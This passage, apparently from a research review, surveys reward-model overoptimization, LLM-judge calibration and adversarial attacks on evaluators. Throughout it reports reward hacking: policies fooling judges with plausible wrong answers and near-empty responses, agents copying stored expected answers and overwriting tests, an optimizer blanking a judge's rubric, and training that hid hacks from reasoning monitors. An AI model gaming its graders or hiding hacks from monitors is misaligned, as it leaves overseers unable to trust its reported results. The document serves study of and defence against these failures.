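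Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores declined later. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A KL penalty worked like early stopping. It stopped the policy's movement sooner but didn't improve the gold score at a given distance, though the researchers warn this could depend on their training settings. They attribute most of the decline to the proxy's failures on outputs unlike its training data.

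The gold model's labels recorded only which answer was better, which left the proxies miscalibrated. After the experiments, the researchers rescaled each proxy's scores to fit the gold model's preference probabilities on a validation set. They note that this rescaling doesn't affect best-of-N and probably wouldn't have affected the reinforcement learning. Calibrating the proxies on ordinary pairs beforehand would therefore probably not have prevented the fall in gold scores.

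The formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's preferences, and the formula had half the error of a quadratic fit.

The original study found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one: the achievable gain grows roughly as

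√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Their model treats the true rewards of different answers as independent normal draws. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and carry no information about any others, so the most an optimizer can do is choose the best of those 2M. The maximum of that many normal draws grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number. Allowing K to grow much beyond log M adds a risk of overoptimization without adding any achievable gain.

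Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to supply between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M) to much smaller proxies. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variance in the peak gold score under best-of-N. Log M fitted almost as well, at 99.0%, but growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse. Under either of the better fits, the peak score rises slowly with more data. Multiplying the comparisons by 500 raised √log M by only 40%. The experiments tested best-of-N and a reweighting of 8,192 sampled answers per prompt, but didn't train a policy, so the fits don't cover answers that the base policy wouldn't have written in 8,192 attempts.

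Wang and colleagues did train policies, in experiments that used a language model with half a billion parameters and averaged five runs per method. Their proxy agreed with a separate gold reward model on 85.7% of pairs. The training objective contained no explicit KL penalty. The table shows the improvement over the initial policy at the point where the gold score peaked:

| Method | Gold score | Proxy score | KL divergence |
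|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 |

Beyond these points, the gold score fell while the proxy score kept rising. The two reward models may use different scales, so the fall is better evidence of overoptimization than the gap between the columns. Best-of-N would need about two trillion samples per prompt to reach a KL divergence of 27. Gao, Schulman and Hilton caution against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization between methods, because reinforcement learning needs a much larger divergence than best-of-N for both optimization and overoptimization. Even so, a policy with a divergence of 27 from its starting point writes answers that a test on base outputs would almost never include.

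## Judge calibration measured during training

Researchers can tell whether a judge stays calibrated during training only if they know which of the policy's new answers are correct. In two 2026 studies, researchers had this information, hid it from the policy and the judge, and got opposite results. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's experiment, the judge's scores stayed close to the policy's true accuracy, and the policy improved. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a policy until the judge passed 94% of its answers, although only 20% were correct.

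### A judge that stayed close to the truth

Agnihotri and Kapoor built their judge, which they call a decision model, by adding an output layer to a Qwen language model with 27 billion parameters. It reads a problem and an answer, and gives a probability p that the answer is correct. Language models tend to favour an option because of its position in a list, so the researchers asked each question with the options in both orders and averaged the results. They then calibrated the judge with Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, a and b, in the formula

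S = σ(a · log(p/(1 − p)) + b).

The fit used 1,024 labelled answers to problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. Four other models wrote these answers, so the fit included none from the policy that the judge would later score. The fitted values were a = 1.04 and b = −0.56, which lower most scores. For example, a raw score of 0.8 becomes 0.71. Both values stayed fixed during training.

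The policy was a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters. It trained with GRPO for 100 steps and wrote eight answers to each of 32 problems per step, or 25,600 answers in all. A program compared every answer with the answer key, but the result counted towards the reward only in a control run that trained on the key itself. Another control gave random rewards, because earlier research had found that Qwen models can improve at math even when the rewards are random. A third run used a "softmax judge", meaning the same 27-billion-parameter model without the added layer, with its ordinary next-word probabilities as scores. The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems:

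| Reward | Accuracy after training | Judge's ECE on the policy's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 72.2% | |
| Random | 72.8% | |
| Softmax judge | 75.5% | 0.141 |
| Decision model | 76.8% | 0.074 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | |

These controls are good evidence that the judge's scores caused the improvement and worked about as well as the answer key on these problems. The 95% interval for the difference between the two runs is −1.8 to 1.5 percentage points.

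The controls are much weaker evidence that calibration mattered. The softmax judge got the same Platt scaling on the same labelled answers, and no run used an uncalibrated judge. The decision model had half the softmax judge's ECE, but the policy it trained was only 1.3 points more accurate (interval −0.5 to 3.1). The policy showed no sign of exploiting either judge.

Both judges underestimated the policy's accuracy throughout the 100 training steps. On average, the decision model's scores were 0.04 to 0.06 too low, and the softmax judge's were 0.09 to 0.13 too low. ECE can't be smaller than the average gap between score and accuracy, so this gap accounted for most of the calibration error in both cases. Scoring too low overall does little harm in GRPO, where ranking within each group matters more. When only one of the eight answers was correct, the decision model ranked it first 59% of the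 time and the softmax judge 52%, compared with 12.5% for random ranking.

### The same judge on harder problems

Agnihotri and Kapoor also trained the policy for 50 steps on 1,758 problems that the base policy had solved in at most three of eight attempts. The reward here included partial credit for the steps before an answer's first error. The judge was now overconfident, giving final answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct when only 17% were. Its ECE rose to 0.11.

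This reversal can happen even if the policy doesn't exploit the judge. Of the answers used for calibration, 36% were correct, and Platt scaling builds that share into every score. Suppose the share changes, but the judge's scores for correct answers and for wrong answers are distributed as before. Bayes' rule then multiplies each answer's odds of being correct by the pool's new odds divided by its old odds. An answer with a score of 0.5 should get 0.27 in a pool where 17% are correct, and 0.82 in a pool where 72% are. So the same judge will give scores that are too high on hard problems and too low on easy ones. Agnihotri and Kapoor also blame the mixed difficulty of the calibration answers.

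The judge's error rate supports this reading. It accepted 9 to 10% of wrong answers throughout the run, and that rate should have risen if the policy was learning to exploit the judge. But because most answers were wrong and the judge accepted only 65% of the correct ones, only about 58% of the answers it accepted were right. The policy reached 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% for a policy trained on the answer key for the same problems, a difference within the noise.

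All these results come from one random seed, one small policy and only math problems. Evaluating the same checkpoint twice gave 74.9% and 73.9%, so gaps of about a point mean little. Calibration may also be harder in other fields. When the decision model scored programs written by other models, only 74% of the programs with a raw score above 0.9 were correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor point out that a judge reading code without running it can't see a rare case that makes a hidden test fail.

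### A judge that passed nearly everything

In Zhou's main experiment, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters was both policy and judge. It wrote four answers to each of 128 GSM8K problems, then judged them without an answer key, accepting those it scored at 0.5 or higher. Zhou then trained the policy with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make accepted ones more likely relative to rejected ones. Zhou ran this process for two rounds with three random seeds. To keep accuracy low and give the judge many wrong answers to catch, Zhou made the policy answer in a short fixed format with its reasoning mode turned off.

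On 1,319 test problems, the share of answers the judge accepted (the pass rate) rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. In a longer, five-round test, the pass rate stayed near 90% and accuracy remained flat. When Zhou rewarded matches with the answer key instead, the gap between pass rate and accuracy barely changed, so rewarding the judge's verdicts had widened it.

But this judge was already poor before training. It accepted 65% of wrong answers, and only about 28% of the answers it accepted were correct. Training lowered that share to about 21%, almost the same as the accuracy of all the answers together, so by the end a pass was hardly any evidence that an answer was correct. The experiment shows how training can make a weak judge nearly useless, but it doesn't test what happens to a calibrated one.

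Zhou also derives a limit on the gap. Let A be the policy's accuracy, t the share of correct answers the judge accepts, and f its false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts. The pass rate is A·t + (1 − A)·f. Subtracting A gives

gap = (1 − A)·f − A·(1 − t).

The first term counts wrong answers that pass, and the second counts correct answers that fail. Since f can't exceed 1 and the second term can't be negative, the gap is at most 1 − A. Before training, A was 0.209, f was 0.651 and t was about 0.964, so the gap was 0.515 − 0.008, or 0.507. After training, the gap was 0.735, and its maximum possible value was 0.80.

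The limit is just that no judge can pass more than 100% of answers. It rules out a large gap in some cases but doesn't predict where one will occur. The gap can also be small even when the judge is bad. When Zhou let the same policy reason at length, the policy's accuracy was 84% and the gap after training was only 0.09, but the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers.

Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma, a 12-billion-parameter model from Google, as both policy and judge. The gap grew from 0.41 to between 0.56 and 0.63 in three of five seeds and didn't grow in the other two. If this is typical, a single run in which the gap doesn't grow is weak evidence of safety, and Agnihotri and Kapoor have only one run for each reward.

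### Why more judges did not help

An obvious defence is to have a different model check the answers. Zhou gave the Qwen policy's answers to several other judges, none of which had taken part in training. The table shows the share of wrong answers that each accepted:

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 4B (the training judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen 8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen 14B | 57% | 77% |
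| Llama 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen 4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

Every judge became easier to fool, so the policy had learned something more general than one judge's quirks. The wrong answers that the judges accepted were shorter on average than before and cleanly structured, but they contained arithmetic errors.

Requiring three judges to agree gave almost no more protection than using the strictest judge alone. After training, all three accepted 55% of the wrong answers, while Llama, the strictest, accepted 57%. If the judges' errors had been independent, all three would have accepted 47% (0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92). The 55% comes from the seed with the mildest result, and the average over three seeds was 65%.

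Zhou explains this with a simple model in which each judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer the more plausible it looks. The same answers then tend to fool all the judges, so the share of wrong answers that all of them accept is at least the product of their individual false-positive rates. Training that makes wrong answers look more plausible raises every judge's false-positive rate. In this model, a voting rule doesn't help if an extra vote to accept can never turn acceptance into rejection.

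Using the ensemble as the reward made the problem worse. The policy learned to produce answers that all three judges accepted, and the share of wrong answers they accepted unanimously rose from 41% to 73%. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge, which again had no role in training, accepted 85% of wrong answers, up from 56%. However, Zhou's ensembles combine verdicts, which is a different defence from using disagreement between evaluators as a sign of uncertainty.

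### Making the judge answer first

Zhou first tried a prompt that told the judge to solve the problem itself before scoring and to reject the answer if unsure. The judge still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers. Zhou then made a small change, requiring the judge to write out its own final answer before making any comparison and passing a candidate only if it matched that answer. This lowered the rate to 1.2%, with the candidate visible to the judge throughout. That is one error in about 90 wrong answers, but a larger test gave similar results. When the judge solved all 1,319 problems without seeing the candidates, it accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones.

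This works because a judge that finds its answer independently can accept a wrong candidate only by making the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those problems, which was about 7%. The actual rate is lower because two wrong answers to a math problem seldom agree. The false-positive rate of 71.9% under the first prompt is far above this limit, so the candidate must have influenced the judge's verdict, even if the judge appeared to solve the problems itself.

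In effect, the judge writes an answer key and grades against it, so the problem must have a definite answer and the judge must be able to find it. Zhou tested the second condition on programming problems, using best-of-16 selection without training. Having an 8-billion-parameter judge commit to its own solution first cut the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true pass rate from 0.38 to 0.23. With a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 0.59 to 0.64.

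Some of the benefit may come from extra computation. In the Gemma experiments, the judge that solved problems itself could reason for up to 2,048 tokens, while the one that scored candidates directly was limited to 256. This difference matters little in practice, but it makes it harder to attribute the benefit to the order of the steps alone.

The remedy, a judge that solves problems without seeing the candidate answers, also held up as a training reward. It accepted none of about 380 wrong answers in six rounds across three seeds. The reward therefore met the requirement that scores not overstate quality, but the policy's accuracy stayed essentially flat.

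### What might explain the opposite results

Low accuracy gives a policy more wrong answers with which to fool the judge, so room for error is a natural explanation. It fits Zhou's own comparisons, where the gap was large at 21% accuracy and small at 84%. Agnihotri and Kapoor's run on hard problems is a useful counterexample, because the policy there was wrong even more often:

| | Hard-problem run | Zhou's self-play |
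|---|---|---|
| Judge | 27B | 4B |
| Policy | 1.7B | 4B, the same model |
| Policy's accuracy | 17% | 21% |
| Wrong answers accepted early on | 9–10% | 65% |
| Wrong answers accepted at the end | 9–10% | 91% |
| Answers written during training | 12,800 | 1,024 |

Room for error is evidently not enough to produce hacking. The table is also evidence against training length as the explanation, since Zhou's policy fooled its judge after writing less than a tenth as many answers as Agnihotri and Kapoor's. But the two methods differ, so the number of answers doesn't measure how far each policy moved. A longer run might also have exposed a weakness in Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge.

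A longer experiment gives some reason to worry about that. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies to answer medical and science questions. A judge decided which rubric criteria each answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. With a weak judge, performance on a separate medical benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, a decline that measuring at step 100 would have missed.

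Self-judging can't be essential either, because the final gap was still 0.40 when Zhou trained the Qwen policy on Llama's verdicts. But Llama's error rates before training already imply a gap of about 0.3, so this training may have added little. Switching judges also changed how strict the judge was, so the effect of self-judging itself is unclear. Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge and policy are both Qwen models and may share some errors.

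Neither study isolates the judge's strength, because neither trained the same policy on judges that differed only in that respect. Mahmoud and colleagues come closer. They kept the recipe fixed and changed only the judge, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria that the judge had newly credited and counted those that three leading models unanimously rejected:

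| Judge and subject | First measurement | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, medical | 39% | 65% |
| Weak, science | 63% | 75% |
| Strong, medical | 15–21% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Strong, science | 19–28% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on medical questions with the weak judge, showed nearly the same rise as the 7-billion-parameter policy in the table. This suggests the judge's accuracy matters more than its size relative to the policy. The evidence is limited because each setting had only one run and the reference was a panel of models. Policies can learn to deceive a reference model too, as happened in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*.

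Training with a strong judge also didn't ensure better answers. On medical questions, the same three leading models preferred the policy trained with the strong judge on 86% of prompts when they used the criteria, but preferred the untrained policy on 78% when they judged overall quality. About 90% of the weight in the criteria rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Training made the answers more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. A judge can be calibrated on whether an answer meets such criteria and still predict quality poorly, because the criteria define the wrong outcome.

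### The direction of the judge's errors

Before training began, Zhou's judge greatly overrated wrong answers, while Agnihotri and Kapoor's underrated the policy's answers on the full problem set. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) tested whether the direction of a judge's error matters, using a setting where a program can compute true quality exactly. Their policy, a 4-billion-parameter model, explained why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action. True quality was high if the explanation cited the features that determined the decision and left out irrelevant ones. They trained the policy for 150 steps on various faulty rewards and measured true quality throughout.

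| Reward used in training | Reward minus true quality, late in training | True quality at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Exact (two runs) | 0 | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Doesn't penalize irrelevant features (two runs) | +0.46, +0.56 | 0.67, 0.64 |
| Based on outdated rules (two runs) | −0.31, −0.38 | 0.88, 0.84 |
| Random errors on 15% of features (two runs) | −0.15, −0.16 | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Language-model judge (one run) | +0.04 | 0.87 |

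True quality started at 0.73. Under the reward that ignored irrelevant features, the policy learned to pad its explanations, and one late example cited eight features though only three decided the case. The reward based on outdated rules did no measurable harm, although its average error was almost as large, in the opposite direction.

Underrating can do harm, as the runs with random errors show. The outdated rules did less harm because they rarely changed which answer ranked higher. In a test before training, the reward with outdated rules scored the worse of two explanations higher in only about 2 to 4% of pairs, compared with 14% for the reward with random errors and 21% for the one that allowed padding. Among rewards with equally bad rankings, Arunkumar and colleagues estimate that those that overrated quality did 2.3 times as much damage as those that underrated it. They suggest that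 the policy can move towards an overrated behaviour, whereas underrating good answers mostly wastes the training signal.

The size of these effects is uncertain. When the researchers repeated the experiment with different software and models, the damage from the padding reward fell from about 0.22 to between 0.02 and 0.10. The ratio between overrating and underrating was 3.2, with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5. One replication also complicates the idea that weak policies are most at risk. A policy has to be able to produce the overrated behaviour before it can exploit it. A model that started with a true quality of 0.67 suffered no clear damage, but after more initial training raised its quality to 0.76, it learned to pad and lost 0.09 compared with training on the exact reward.

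A medical example also favours strictness. *EvidenceRL* (2026) describes training with a similarity measure as the reward, with a threshold so high that it missed 42% of correct answers. When it accepted an answer, a separate judge agreed 98.0% of the time for trained policies and 97.2% for untrained ones, so the measure's acceptances were no less reliable after training.

The direction of the judge's average error doesn't explain every result, since Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge was overconfident on hard problems and the policy still didn't exploit it. The judge's false-positive rate at the start of training fits the results better. Zhou proposes multiplying this rate by the policy's error rate to get a warning sign before training. The product is about 0.51 for the self-play experiment and 0.08 for the hard-problem run. Zhou's test of Llama as its own judge also fits, since the judge initially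 accepted only 13% of wrong answers and there was less inflation.

The starting acceptance rate and share of hacked answers can't fully predict how training will go. In simulations reported in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), runs began with the same values for both, but correctness soon fell as the reward rose in some runs and rose with the reward in others. The difference depended on which answers the verifier rejected, because making those less likely also changes the probability of similar answers. The most direct test of calibration, training the same policy on one judge with and without it, is also still missing. Neither Zhou nor Agnihotri and Kapoor ran this test.

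### When the measurement becomes part of the reward

All these studies detected errors with information that the training didn't use. The judge's own score can't replace that information. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weak judge, the judge's score was still at or near its highest value at the end of training, long after the panel's score had peaked.

Since answer keys and expert panels are often unavailable, Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a signal that needs neither. They had the policy write answers with the criteria in its prompt, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the criteria. The difference should shrink as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. The signal tracked the panel's score with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and its best value came within 100 steps of the panel's peak in every run.

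Such a signal may stop working once training rewards or penalizes it. Google accidentally demonstrated this with another source of evidence, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. That reasoning can reveal reward hacking, for instance when the model writes that it will special-case a test instead of solving the task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied, by mistake, to the written reasoning.

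Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. During the run, solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, while words about hacking in the reasoning became 61% less common. The share of hacks with no mention in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

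If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, unmentioned hacks would have roughly quadrupled while openly mentioned ones fell by about 10%. Counting only the mentioned hacks would have suggested that the model's behavior had improved slightly. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start.

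## Outputs that exploit how the evaluator reads

The policies in these training runs found a judge's weaknesses while answering ordinary problems. Someone who deliberately searches for weaknesses can also find outputs that almost no policy would write. Calibration on natural answers gives almost no information about such outputs, because a calibration set will almost never contain one.

### Too rare to sample but easy to find

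Suppose a judge gives 0.99 to any answer that ends with 20 suitable tokens, and one token in 1,000 is suitable at each position. A random string of 20 tokens works with probability 10^-60, so no test set will include a string that works, and the weakness has no measurable effect on the ECE. But if the score also rises slightly with each suitable token, a search that tries tokens at one position at a time and keeps those that raise the score can find a working string in about 20,000 attempts.

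Real searches can take just as little compute. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, took answers that a reward model with 3 billion parameters had correctly scored below a better answer. They edited each one until it outscored the better answer, scoring 256 variants per step and keeping the best 16. When the edits replaced words with plausible alternatives, 99.3% of attempts succeeded, taking an average of 49 steps, or about 12,500 scored variants.

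Ordinary training differs because it can reinforce only what the policy already writes occasionally. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment in which Egashira and colleagues added faults to an accurate checker for arithmetic problems. When the checker accepted any answer containing a certain keyword, the policy's final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a policy trained on the accurate checker. With a different trigger, accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The policy didn't learn to use a trigger that worked only half the time. The damage depended on how often the policy produced the trigger at the start and how much reward it gained by doing so.

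A deliberate search doesn't depend on such luck. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a policy specifically to attack a reward model. Its reward was the target model's score minus a multiple of a second reward model's score, as long as the target's score stayed above a threshold. The policy therefore looked for answers that the target overrated and the second model scored very low. For comparison, the researchers trained an ordinary policy against each target for three times as many steps as gave the best results. An attack succeeded if the target scored an answer above an alternative that human judges considered better:

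| Target reward model | Ordinary overoptimization | Deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27B | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70B | 24% | 83% |
| Nemotron-4, 340B | 18% | 79% |

Human judges assessed only about 50 answers per method, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance. One model overrated answers that repeated the prompt, another overlooked gibberish inside long texts, and the third overrated text without punctuation. The attacks transferred weakly or not at all between models.

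A capable policy that can reason about how it will be graded may find exploits without luck or a long search. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes policies that learn to treat the evaluator as an object separate from the task. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports a simple case in which contract-review agents with file access found saved results from earlier tests and copied the expected answers. One wrote in its reasoning that it would output the exact string the grader expected. These agents passed all 47 cases, whereas the same setup without file access passed 68.1%. Wahi caught the cheating because the agents passed a faulty test case that no honest analysis could have passed. The agents exploited access to stored answers, but a policy could use similar reasoning to exploit a judge's preferences.

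### Answers with almost nothing in them

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a weakness by accident when a training run collapsed. The policy's answers had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens of generic opening phrases with no solution, yet the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted them. The researchers then gave a range of judges ten near-empty responses, such as a single punctuation mark or an announcement that a solution would follow. The judges had the correct answer, so they only had to check whether the response contained it.

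| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Near-empty responses accepted, on average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Claude 4 | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |

Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o were equally accurate on ordinary answers, but Qwen2.5-72B accepted more than four times as many of the near-empty ones. A test on ordinary answers could not have revealed this difference. Neither larger judges nor judges that reasoned before deciding were reliably safer. Having the judge reason and then vote over five attempts lowered the average acceptance rate for near-empty answers from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B, but raised it from 12.6% to 40.4% for Qwen2.5-7B.

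Removing the question from the judge's prompt helped more. On school math problems, it cut Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate from 87.6% to zero. Perhaps a judge that sees the question solves it, finds that its solution matches the reference answer, and overlooks that the response contains no answer. On general reasoning questions, where a judge often needs to see the question, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

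The judges in the table date from 2024 and 2025, so these rates may not hold for current ones. A judge that rejects these ten responses may still wrongly accept others. Gupta and Joshi report that Li and colleagues searched among the tokens a judge was likely to write and found some that produced false-positive rates above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. Those rates are an upper bound. In a more realistic test with appended tokens, the rates were 27.5% to 58% for judges based on Llama and at most 23% for those based on Qwen and Gemma.

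In 2024, *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* showed that a "null model", which gives the same response to every prompt, could achieve high win rates on automatic benchmarks judged by a language model. *Style Over Substance* (2026) reports that more recent judges, which assess safety, can still reverse their verdicts when an answer is put in a wrapper that leaves its content unchanged.

### The same meaning with a different score

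*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 changes to the answer pairs in RewardBench, such as paraphrases, typos and altered formats, that should not affect which answer is better. All ten leading reward models tested became less accurate, and the model with the highest accuracy on the original pairs lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes. In RewardBench's math pairs, the correct solution always presents its final answer in one format and the wrong solution in another. Swapping the two formats cut one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%, so the model had partly learned to recognize the format. Like the verification line in the earlier example, such a format stops being evidence of correctness once a policy learns to use it for every answer.

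Newer evaluators have the same problem. *EST-PRM* (2026) tested five process reward models, which score each step of a solution separately. Some were most sensitive to the position of steps and others to added steps, and the most accurate model on ordinary solutions was not necessarily the most robust. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained against a process reward model. When its solutions were rephrased, the policy lost 43% of its gain in reward, so that share of the gain had come from wording.

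### A loop that found a judge's favourite words

In Wahi's study of judges in optimization loops, a language model repeatedly rewrote the instructions for an agent that checks contract clauses against company policy. The agent decided whether each clause violated the policy and explained its decision, and a judge compared the explanation with a human reviewer's. The judge favoured certain terms, and the rewritten instructions exploited this by telling the agent to begin every explanation with a stock passage full of them. The share of explanations that the judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at identifying violations.

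These percentages are the agent's pass rate under the judge, not the judge's accuracy. They also rest on few cases. The suites that scored explanations had at most 19 cases each, and no single set that small can produce both percentages, so the two rates must pool several suites or count different cases. The size of the change is uncertain, though its direction is clear.

The other result comes from six rounds of work on a different judge, which rated code quality in 54 directories from 1 to 5. Wahi calls this work calibration, but measured how often the judge's rating exactly matched a reference rating. The first version matched 25 of the 54. The next four rounds changed the instructions, for example by adding stricter definitions and capping the score for known defects, and each produced between 23 and 25 matches. In the sixth round, the judge had to write its reasons before its score,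 and it matched 28.

That is three more than at the start, from a single run. Only 15 of the reference ratings came from people, and a model tuned on those 15 supplied the rest. The judge matched 80% of the ratings in a 15-directory subset used for tuning, which implies it matched only about 41% in the other 39. The six rounds show how hard it was to improve this judge by rewording its instructions, but Wahi didn't test whether an optimizer would have found the final version harder to exploit.

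In an early version of this loop, the optimizer exploited the software around the judge. It replaced the judge's rubric with a placeholder, so the judge's replies no longer contained ratings. The software filled in a 3 for each missing rating. Because 3 was close to the human average, the mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop selected the empty rubric as the best version. Wahi now gives the final decision to mechanical checks and treats the judge's verdict as advice.

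### Training evaluators on attacks

The natural response is adversarial training, in which developers collect outputs that fool an evaluator, label them as bad and train the evaluator on them. Zhao and colleagues cut 20,000 model-written solutions down to their first sentences and labelled these fragments as wrong. They then trained two judges on the fragments and 160,000 ordinary examples. The new judges accepted only 0.1% and 0.8% of the near-empty responses on average, although none of those responses were in the added data.

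Most of this improvement came from training on the ordinary examples, not the adversarial ones. An earlier judge with the same 7-billion-parameter base model, trained only on the ordinary examples, accepted 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the untrained base model. The adversarial examples mattered more in the worst case, cutting the rate from 11.5% to 2.9%. Accuracy on ordinary answers hardly changed.

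A low success rate for known attacks is reassuring only if a new search also fails to find attacks that work. Li and colleagues trained judges on tokens found in an earlier search, then used the judges as rewards in GRPO. Average false positives per run fell from 655 to 42, and the training prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judges. But when the researchers searched again, they found new tokens that the retrained judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

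Bukharin and colleagues repeated the cycle of attack and retraining, adding about 1,000 adversarial pairs to the training data. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. Policies trained against the hardened reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual, though this took about three times as much computation. The reward model may still have had weaknesses, because the attack uses a second reward model to identify bad answers and so misses any that both models overrate.

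Tamber and colleagues used larger searches and combined several kinds of adversarial training. The table shows how often each attack succeeded against their 3-billion-parameter reward model, with the average number of search steps in brackets. Failed searches count as 512 steps, the maximum:

| Attack | Ordinary training | Combined adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambling letters and words | 93.3% (98) | 62.7% (276) |
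| Token swaps guided by the model's gradients | 95.3% (94) | 64.7% (272) |
| Plausible word replacements | 99.3% (49) | 97.0% (83) |
| Inserting an unrelated sentence | 2.3% | 0.03% |

The last row counts any rise in score, which is much easier to achieve than overtaking a better answer. The training made most attacks harder but prevented only some of them. The high success rate for word replacements is partly misleading, since some replacements may have actually improved the answer.

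Defences also transferred poorly between attacks. Training on gradient-guided swaps cut that attack's success rate to 68.3%, but plausible word replacements still succeeded 97.0% of the time. Training on paraphrases hardly helped against any of the searches. Wu and colleagues had found that it helped much more against their fixed rewordings, cutting the accuracy loss on difficult chat prompts from 16.6 to 8.7 percentage points. They had also predicted that attacks tailored to a model would do more damage than their own changes. Robustness against fixed rewordings is therefore weak evidence of robustness against a search.

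In a test on a document-retrieval model, Tamber and colleagues found that adversarial training looked much more effective when they used a smaller search for attacks than when they used a larger one. Larger evaluators weren't consistently more robust. Among three Skywork reward models, the one with 3 billion parameters generally resisted attacks better than those with 1 billion and 8 billion.

Hardening the reward models improved the policies modestly. A language-model judge preferred answers from policies trained with the hardened reward models in about 46% of comparisons and answers from policies trained with the ordinary one in 39% to 43%, with the rest tied. Ordinary training may rarely reach the weaknesses that these searches find, so removing them may make little difference.

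### Does the evaluator have to keep pace?

An evaluator that resists one policy may fail against a stronger one. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier, working without reference answers, whose false-positive rate rose from 32% to 83% as the models writing the answers became stronger, even though those models weren't training against it. This suggests that developers must keep improving the evaluator as the policy improves. Updating the two together may not be enough, since *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that they can converge on shared blind spots. Switching judges may not help either, since Zhou's policy also learned errors that fooled judges it had never trained against.

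The opposing view is that an evaluator needs to be robust only to outputs the policy can reach. Gupta and Joshi's main conclusion supports this. Across the studies they reviewed, the harm from a checker's errors depended less on how frequent they were than on whether the policy could find and reproduce them. Kwa and colleagues found a high-scoring token sequence, but it was far too improbable for an ordinary training run to produce. Requiring evaluators to resist every such sequence would rule out some that work well in practice.

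This view is right about any particular training run, but it is hard to know in advance what a policy can reach. Small changes to the training data can make a difference. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues in which policies could overwrite the tests that graded their code. Six models were first trained on example solutions, only 1.2% of which contained hacking. Two of the six began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true quality collapsed. Without the examples, two of eight models learned to hack, but their true quality only stopped improving.

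Attacks designed by researchers can also miss what a policy will find. One process reward model resisted gradient-based attacks, yet a policy trained against it still learned to exploit it. This is a good reason to test such models in three ways, as *Reward Under Attack* (2026) does: with harmless rewordings, with a deliberate search, and by training a policy and checking whether its accuracy rises with its reward. Few defences have passed the last kind of test. Only seven of the 58 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey tested a defence against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

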